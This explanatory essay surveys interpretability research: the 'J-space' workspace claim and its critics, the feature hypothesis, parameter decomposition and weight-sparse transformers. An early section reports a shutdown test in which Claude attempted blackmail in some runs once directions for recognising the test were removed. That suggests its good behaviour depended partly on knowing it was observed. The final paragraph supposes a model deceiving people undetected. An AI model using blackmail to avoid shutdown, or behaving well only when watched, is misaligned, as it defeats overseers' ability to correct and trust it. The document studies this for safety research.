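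Nanda doubts that the lens is the only good way to find this memory and expects it to miss some concepts and give wrong results for others. Gurnee and colleagues also regard it as an approximation. They found that, in some layers, the sparse autoencoder latents most closely aligned with the J-space affected the next layer more strongly than the token directions did. So the underlying directions may be real, while their division into single tokens may come from the tool.

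### Reading the lens for warning signs

The lens may be useful to an engineer even if it doesn't show the model's true units. In one safety test, Claude played an email assistant that could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. Before Claude had written anything, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that Claude had recognised the situation as artificial. Claude attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but in 13 of 180 after the researchers removed the directions for 28 such tokens.

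That looks like evidence that Claude had behaved well partly because it recognised the test. But Nanda points out that removing these directions also makes Claude less likely to write the corresponding words, and a model that never writes "this is a test" may reason differently afterwards. The experiment therefore can't easily separate the effect of recognising the test from the effect of saying so. Nanda expects the lens to be good at suggesting explanations of a model's behaviour and less good at confirming them.

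### Did the definition change to fit the finding?

Anthropic published Nanda's review alongside two other invited responses in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Dehaene and Naccache see close parallels between the J-space and the brain's workspace. They have a stake in the comparison, since the workspace theory is their own and the Anthropic team added some experiments in response to their questions. But they also identify several differences.

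The brain sustains the contents of its workspace through loops of activity, whereas information in a transformer passes through the layers once for each token. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that the sequence of layers, or the model's ability to read its own output, may partly make up for the lack of loops. Their theory also predicts dedicated workspace neurons, but the J-space uses the same neurons as the rest of the model's processing. In their first draft, they objected that nobody had shown ignition, and a later experiment only partly answered this objection.

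The consciousness researcher Erik Hoel rejects the label because of such differences. In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, Hoel (2026) argues that Gurnee and colleagues dropped the requirements that a transformer can't meet, such as separate modules and feedback, and kept those that naturally accompany the ability to report information. Hoel asks how a model could report information without also being able to reason with it and generalise from it.

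What a network reports can differ from how it reasons. Earlier work by the same Anthropic team found that Claude's description of how it adds numbers had little to do with how it added them. A network might also use one direction for saying "spider" and another for looking up how many legs a spider has. The swaps could have revealed such a separation, and the swaps of number words may have done so. The finding about reasoning therefore doesn't follow trivially from how the lens works.

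Hoel's charge that the theory is unfalsifiable concerns subjective experience. If a theory equates consciousness with what a system can report, and researchers also use reports to detect it, then the evidence can never contradict the prediction. That would be a serious objection to using the J-space as a test for consciousness. It does not affect the claim that Claude stores intermediate results in certain directions, because any of the swaps could have failed and many did.

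Hoel's criticism of the workspace's boundaries is stronger. Gurnee and colleagues place the workspace between about 38% and 92% of the way through the network and treat the last layers as "motor" layers that prepare the next word. They concede that the upper boundary was "somewhat post-hoc" and that they have no principled definition of the difference between workspace and motor layers. In Sonnet 4.5, the layers do fall into three blocks based on how the token directions are arranged. In some other models the change is more gradual, and they note that showing only a sample of the layers makes the blocks look sharper.

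In Qwen, Nanda's team found four or five overlapping bands. Hoel also cites someone else's early analysis of several open models, which found no sharp division into three bands, but cautions that it wasn't an exact replication. These results don't undermine Nanda's claim, because a shared memory doesn't need sharp boundaries, but they weaken the idea of a distinct workspace with an entrance and an exit.

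### What does "workspace" add to "shared memory"?

Calling the J-space a shared working memory already implies that it holds intermediate results and that several later steps can use them. The name "workspace" implies more:

| Prediction | Does "shared memory" imply it? | Result in Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Different operations can use one stored concept | Yes | Reliable for countries, rare or absent for animals and numbers |
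| Routine processing bypasses the store | Partly | Supported, most clearly by the counting test |
| Contents compete for limited room | Partly | True of some combinations |
| Entry is sudden and all-or-nothing | No | A sudden change occurs, both inside and outside the J-space |
| Isolated specialist processors surround the store | No | Not shown |
| Feedback loops sustain the contents | No | Absent within a single pass |

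Bypassing gets a "partly" because Nanda's argument from efficiency also predicts it, at least for information that only one circuit needs.

The test of competition gave mixed results. When Claude held two concepts in mind while copying a sentence, both often appeared at the same word, roughly as chance would predict. But when it held a concept and the answer to a sum, where one appeared, the other did too only 9% of the time, compared with 29% expected by chance. The answer also appeared somewhere in the text in only 72% of trials, instead of 95%. The J-space's capacity is hard to state as a single number. After a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at once across the layers, and one or two in any single layer. After a few animals, nearly all of an 80-word list of animals was present, including those Claude had not yet read. The 25 active directions may therefore represent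 only a few ideas.

To look for ignition, the researchers fed Claude blends of two countries, in gradually varying proportions, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In the early layers, the activations also changed gradually. From about 38% of the way through the network, they jumped from one country to the other when the proportions crossed a threshold. The researchers could measure this without the lens, which makes it better evidence than the blocks of layers.

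But the activations outside the J-space also became all-or-nothing, only slightly later and less sharply. This fits Hoel's plainer description, that the model commits to one interpretation of an ambiguous input, as well as it fits ignition. In the brain, ignition also involves activity that amplifies and sustains itself, which this experiment did not show.

So far, the theory has been most clearly useful for suggesting experiments that the idea of "shared memory" alone might not have prompted. For example, psychologists test deliberate control by asking people to avoid an answer that comes to mind automatically. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude sentences that implied a concept, such as one about croissants and the Louvre, and asked it to name either the country or a different one. Removing the "France" direction from the early part of the workspace hardly affected Claude's ability to name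 the country, but it made Claude about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different country. Claude apparently uses that direction to hold back the obvious answer, a more specific role than storing an intermediate result.

Another of Dehaene and Naccache's suggestions came from conditioning experiments, in which people and animals seem to need conscious access to link two stimuli separated by a pause. In the version for Claude, a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river", with some distracting words in between. Preliminary results indicate that removing the J-space impairs Claude's prediction of the last word when the gap is long, but not when the two words are adjacent. This is a little surprising for a transformer, because attention can retrieve "violin" directly however far back it is. But a longer gap may make the task harder, and removing the J-space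 tends to impair harder tasks more. Comparing the long-gap task with an equally difficult task that has no gap would show whether the gap itself matters.

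## Must a neural network have understandable parts at all?

A neural network can lack understandable parts. Suppose someone labels a million inputs "yes" or "no" by tossing a coin, then trains a large network until it has memorised every label. The labels contain a million bits of information. A researcher could find neurons that affect the network's answers, but any explanation that predicted all the answers would have to be nearly as long as the list of labels.

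Language models do well on text they have never seen, so they must have learned some regularities. Ayonrinde and Jaburi base much of their argument on this, and define structure as compressibility. But they also remark that zipping a file doesn't obviously help anyone understand it. A language model could likewise have structure that doesn't divide into parts a person can understand. Interpretability researchers mostly assume that it does, and when a method gives disappointing results, they tend to look for a better one.

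### The strong feature hypothesis

Lewis Smith was working on sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind when he wrote *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), which examines the assumptions behind them. He accepts the weak claim that networks represent many things as directions, but questions the strong claim that they compute with nothing else. Researchers often also assume monosemanticity, which means that each direction has a single meaning that a person can understand in isolation. If all this were true, a large enough catalogue of features would describe the whole model, and developers could check its safety by going through the catalogue.

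Finding thousands of clear features supports only the weak claim. Even a network that computed entirely with directions might not have a readable catalogue of them. Smith gives the example of a variable that counts how many times a program has repeated a step. The variable matches nothing in the program's input or output. Someone who looked only at the texts that activated it would probably see no pattern, although it would make sense to anyone who knew the program.

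Smith's deeper objection comes from Dennett, who argued that a system can know something without containing anything that stands for it. A chess program might look up a stored rule for how knights move, but something then has to apply that rule. If applying it always took another stored rule, the regress would never end, so at some point the program must behave correctly without consulting one. Saying that a model "has an Arabic feature" only begins to explain how it recognises Arabic, because something has to compute the feature. DeepMind's AlphaZero chooses chess moves partly by searching through possible continuations. When it prefers one move to another, the reason may be spread over the entire search, with no single place where a researcher could read it.

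The regress shows that some knowledge must be tacit in this way, but not how much. Tree search is a poor example of something people can't understand, because programmers wrote it and can explain each step. AlphaZero's search is evidence against features being the only units of explanation, but it leaves open whether networks have understandable mechanisms of another kind. In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that the title should have said "is wrong" rather than "could be wrong", because the regress probably always ruled out versions of the hypothesis that include monosemanticity.

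### Too much to compress?

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) made a broader attack in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They regard AI models as complex systems, in which huge numbers of components interact weakly and nonlinearly. Meteorologists don't trace every molecule in the atmosphere, and psychologists rarely explain behaviour neuron by neuron. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could reduce its behaviour to the kilobyte or so that a person can take in at once. If someone could, the model probably didn't need to be so large. Such a short explanation would also leave out the edge cases, where many of the risks lie.

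Size alone doesn't make a neural network impossible to understand, because nobody has to hold the whole explanation in mind. People can study one part at a time, as they do with the articles in an encyclopaedia. This fails only if the parts interact so much that people can't understand one without most of the others. Hendrycks and Hiscott support the claim that parts interact this much mainly by analogy. They also cite evidence that models often keep much of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, but spare components would explain that too.

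The argument from edge cases is better. Even the handmade curve detectors, which were built from an unusually complete account of how the network detects curves, could not handle varied colours and textures as the originals did.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also think the field's record is poor. Their article in AI Frontiers describes a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence until researchers tried a different dataset. It also describes a DeepMind team that spent months identifying components of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla that carried out a task, only to find that the components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. These are fair criticisms of particular findings, but they don't establish that networks lack understandable parts, since we would expect a similar record if the parts existed but were hard to find.

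Hendrycks and Hiscott instead propose representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. This also requires a model to represent honesty in a form that researchers can recognise. Hendrycks and Hiscott therefore still expect to find understandable structure, but in these larger patterns rather than in small parts.

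### Laws instead of parts

Physicists can describe a gas without following its molecules. The pressure p, volume V and temperature T of an ideal gas with N molecules obey

pV = NkT,

where k is a constant. Some researchers hope to find comparable laws for neural networks. The nearest thing they have is the scaling laws, which predict how a language model's average error falls as developers increase its size and training data.

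The gas law works because molecules of the same kind are interchangeable and their individual differences average out. Weights in a trained network are not interchangeable, and swapping two of them may change the network's answers. A scaling law can predict a model's average error over billions of words, but not whether the model will say "Austin" or which one strange prompt will get it to ignore its safety training. Such laws could be true and important without answering the questions that led people to look for circuits.

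A forum post, *The limited upside of interpretability*, gives a more principled reason to prefer coarse descriptions. An advanced AI interacting with its environment may be computationally irreducible, meaning that there is no faster way to predict what it will do than to run it. The whole system could well be irreducible even if some of what happens inside it is predictable. The Game of Life can carry out any computation, so no general shortcut predicts how every pattern in it will end, but players can still predict where a glider will go.

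### Explanatory Optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi state an assumption that most interpretability researchers leave unsaid, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form holds that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a certain class of intelligent systems, and its weak form holds that they can understand most of it. The principle would fail if models relied heavily on "alien concepts", which no amount of effort or translation could make intelligible to people.

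The principle resembles the fact that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. Perhaps people with enough time, notes and tools can likewise follow any explanation, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument for this. They also leave it to others to define the class of systems, so the principle is more of a research programme than a testable claim.

Being understandable is also different from having parts. A network might divide cleanly into components that compute with concepts unfamiliar to people, or it might have no distinct features and still follow a procedure people can understand, as AlphaZero's search does.

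The strong form is nearly impossible to refute, because it allows people as much time as they need. The weak form could be tested if someone defined "most", and Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention the share of variance explained as one possibility. That would be a bad choice, because an autoencoder can explain most of the variance and still miss nearly all the true features, as the synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues showed.

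Christopher Potts, a linguist and AI researcher at Stanford, replied to sceptics more directly in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He argues that studying living things does not discourage biologists, and that networks should be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems which people designed and built. This comparison is a good reason to try to understand networks but only a weak reason to expect success, because nobody designed the arrangement of the weights, and Jonas and Kording's methods failed even on a chip that people had designed throughout.

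Potts has a better answer to the charge that interpretability never improves anything. The discovery of induction heads, which help a transformer continue a sequence it has seen before, led to better designs for state space models, a rival to the transformer. Potts concedes that interpretability has no success story in safety yet. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, no analysis of circuits or activations helped to find the cause.

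### What would count against the assumption?

Potts treats the strongest objections as "a call to action". That is a healthy attitude for a researcher, but if every failure is a reason to try harder, no failure can be evidence that the parts aren't there. Ayonrinde and Jaburi go further and accept that a convincing case against even weak Explanatory Optimism should make researchers reconsider their direction, but they don't describe a result that would make that case.

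Smith argued that if a network has a fixed set of true features, large enough autoencoders should converge on them, perhaps with a visible change in the results at the right size. Smith knew of no evidence for this, even in toy models. Later studies of dictionary size and random seeds also found no convergence on a single list of features.

Smith also said that a structure that clearly serves an algorithmic function but can't be described in terms of separate directions would be strong counterevidence. The loop of weekdays is a candidate. *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* points out that the days are in order, which a hypothesis about sparse, unrelated directions gives no reason to expect. The curve that tracks line length is a stronger candidate because Claude uses it as a whole.

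I think these results refute the claim that single directions are the only units, but not the broader assumption that networks have understandable parts, since a curve is also a part that people can understand. Smith warned, however, that anyone can rescue the feature hypothesis by adopting a vaguer definition of "feature". If the definition expands to cover each new discovery, no result can refute the hypothesis.

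In a fairer test, researchers would decide beforehand how long an explanation may be, how much of the model's behaviour it must predict, and on which unfamiliar inputs. If the length needed grew as fast as the models themselves, that would be evidence against decomposability. Researchers could also run their method on the network that memorised coin tosses. If the method produced a few simple mechanisms there, it would be imposing them on the network.

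### Dividing up the weights

One group of researchers still assumes that networks have understandable parts, but looks for them in the weights. These determine how a computation happens, whereas activations are its results. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, introduced this approach in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. They looked for simple components that add up to the original weights, only a few of which are needed for any one input. Their method worked only on toy models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced a method with the same three aims that scales better, and in 2026 a team at Goodfire applied a further version to a small but complete language model.

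That version, described by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, writes each weight matrix as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ.

Each term is a subcomponent. It takes the extent of the incoming activation x along the direction v and outputs that amount along the direction u. If x has no extent along v, the subcomponent contributes nothing, so a researcher can safely delete it for that input. Δ is whatever the subcomponents don't capture, and training pushes it towards zero.

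A second network looks at the model's activations and gives each subcomponent an importance, g, between 0 and 1. Training favours low values. To stop the second network from calling everything unimportant, the method multiplies each subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g)r

and requires the model's output to stay about the same for any r between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 always stays at full strength, while one with g = 0 can take any strength from zero to full. Some values of r are random. Others come from an adversary, a search for the combination that does the most damage.

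Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to the score for a word and another subtracts 5. Deleting both leaves the score unchanged, so a lenient method would label both unimportant. Deleting only one shifts the score by 5, so a stricter method has to label both important.

The requirement also rules out a decomposition that has a separate component for each text in the training data and uses only that component on that text. Such a decomposition would reproduce every output but explain nothing about the model. It fails because the components for other texts spoil the output when they are partly active. A set of components for individual animals would fail for the same reason in the network that draws giraffes from fifty variables.

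The language model had 67 million parameters and four layers. Bushnaq and colleagues allowed 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 were in use after training, and an average of 205 mattered at each position in a text. When they repeated the procedure with between half and four times as many subcomponents available, the number in use hardly changed, whereas the number of transcoder latents in use grew almost in proportion to the number available. The stable number of subcomponents is the best evidence for the method, because one would expect it if the method had found a definite set of parts.

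Some of the parts have clear functions. One pair of subcomponents directs attention to recent words across several attention heads, which a researcher studying one head at a time would miss. Others help the model close an angle bracket. Removing two of them lowered the probability of the closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.046.

Other results are less encouraging. When the model kept only the subcomponents that had some importance, its prediction error rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original had reached after about 12% of its training. The guarantee against damage also failed under a deliberate search for harmful combinations of supposedly unimportant parts to remove. After 20 steps, the output differed from the original's by 0.83 on a scale where 0 means identical. After 320 steps the difference was 40, which means the altered model gave practically no probability to words the original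 predicted. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, since an adversary can exploit faint interference that hardly ever matters, but they have no satisfying answer to how much would be enough.

The size of the second network is another concern. Its published dimensions imply more than 500 million parameters, at least seven times as many as the model under study. The short list of 205 subcomponents depends on this network's output, so even though it doesn't supply any of the model's answers, it has to count towards the length of the description, like the codebook in Dennett's example.

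Bushnaq and colleagues say they assume networks are modular, because otherwise a network couldn't be divided into functional units. They add in a footnote that one must first accept that such mechanisms exist in networks larger than toy models. Their method requires weaker assumptions about a network than a sparse autoencoder does, because every combination of subcomponents is a possible setting of the original weights. But it still searches for sparse, simple parts and returns the best ones it finds.

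### Training a network to have parts

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make a network decomposable from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections, which limited how much it could mix unrelated functions.

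They wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as many nodes as they could while keeping the error below a fixed level, replacing each removed node's activation with its average. The remaining circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary (dense) models with the same overall prediction error. When they deleted a circuit's few nodes from the full model, the model became much worse at the task.

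The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. People can follow this entire computation down to single weights, which nobody has managed for the Dallas prompt. However, the team interpreted only three circuits by hand, chose them for their apparent simplicity, and spent about a day of work on each.

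One circuit in the model decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. If the threshold were 0.15, two open brackets among ten pieces of text would give an average of 0.2, and the model would correctly close both. Among forty pieces, the average would be 0.05, and the model would close only one. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that long nested lists would fool the model. The lists did fool it, as well as dense models of similar ability.

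That is good evidence for the account of the sparse model, because the account predicted a mistake that nobody had looked for. It is only weak evidence about the dense models. They may also average over the text, since attention makes averaging easy, but they could do so through many interacting components that contain nothing like the sparse model's simple circuit.

Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quote. A second test, on when to end a line of code with a colon, had a weaker effect. Because the sparse model was trained specifically to match the dense one, these results show that a translation is possible,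 but are weaker evidence of what the dense model would look like without it.

Another result suggests that the tidiness comes from the training. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models make sense individually, which is not true of dense models. Dense models could still have understandable parts, each spread over many weights.

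Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. At a fixed size, making the weights sparser gives smaller circuits but a less capable model. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues struggled to keep circuits understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They expect that sparse models will probably never match the most capable dense ones. If a network has to give up that much to have readable circuits, perhaps dense networks are efficient partly because they mix jobs together. Gao and colleagues also allow that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

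### Can usefulness stand in for truth?

In late 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues took the pragmatic position that researchers should judge interpretability methods by how useful they are. Researchers can then work without first settling whether networks have true parts. They can also tell when a method fails, by checking whether it beats the alternatives on a task.

But a false account of a mechanism can yield very good predictions. Smith's example is a pocket calculator, whose answers people can predict using ordinary arithmetic whatever happens inside it. A binary machine could calculate 7 × 8 by writing 7 as 111 and shifting it three places to the left, giving 111000, which is 56. Someone who thought the machine looked up the answer in a multiplication table would be wrong about the mechanism, but would mispredict its answers only in unusual cases, such as when a number is too long for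 the machine to store.

People can steer a model without understanding how it works. Bushnaq and colleagues edited one subcomponent by hand so that their model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. They compared this with ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts weights automatically to fit examples and requires no understanding of the mechanism. With 947 examples, fine-tuning produced the surprised face with fewer side effects than the edit. With only ten, it had fewer side effects than the edit on nearby text but more on text in general. The researchers had picked this task because it suited their method, though they describe the edit as a first attempt.

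Hendrycks and Hiscott report that sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. That result is a good reason not to use them for that task, but it doesn't show that their latents are unreal, because a real component may carry only part of the relevant information.

An account's usefulness is better evidence that it is true when the task takes the model outside the conditions in which researchers developed the account. The long lists were such a test, because the circuit implied a failure that did not show in the model's ordinary behaviour. Fine-tuning towards a surprised face is weaker evidence, because the examples already contained the answer.

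How accurately a tool must describe a network's parts depends on what the developer uses it for. A tool can help find an example of dangerous behaviour just by pointing to it, since the developer can confirm it by other means. Ruling out such behaviour is much harder. Smith draws a comparison with bacteria, which act as if they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible although nothing inside them represents that goal. If a model could similarly deceive people without a component that represents deception, a search of its features would find nothing, even if those features had worked well for steering.
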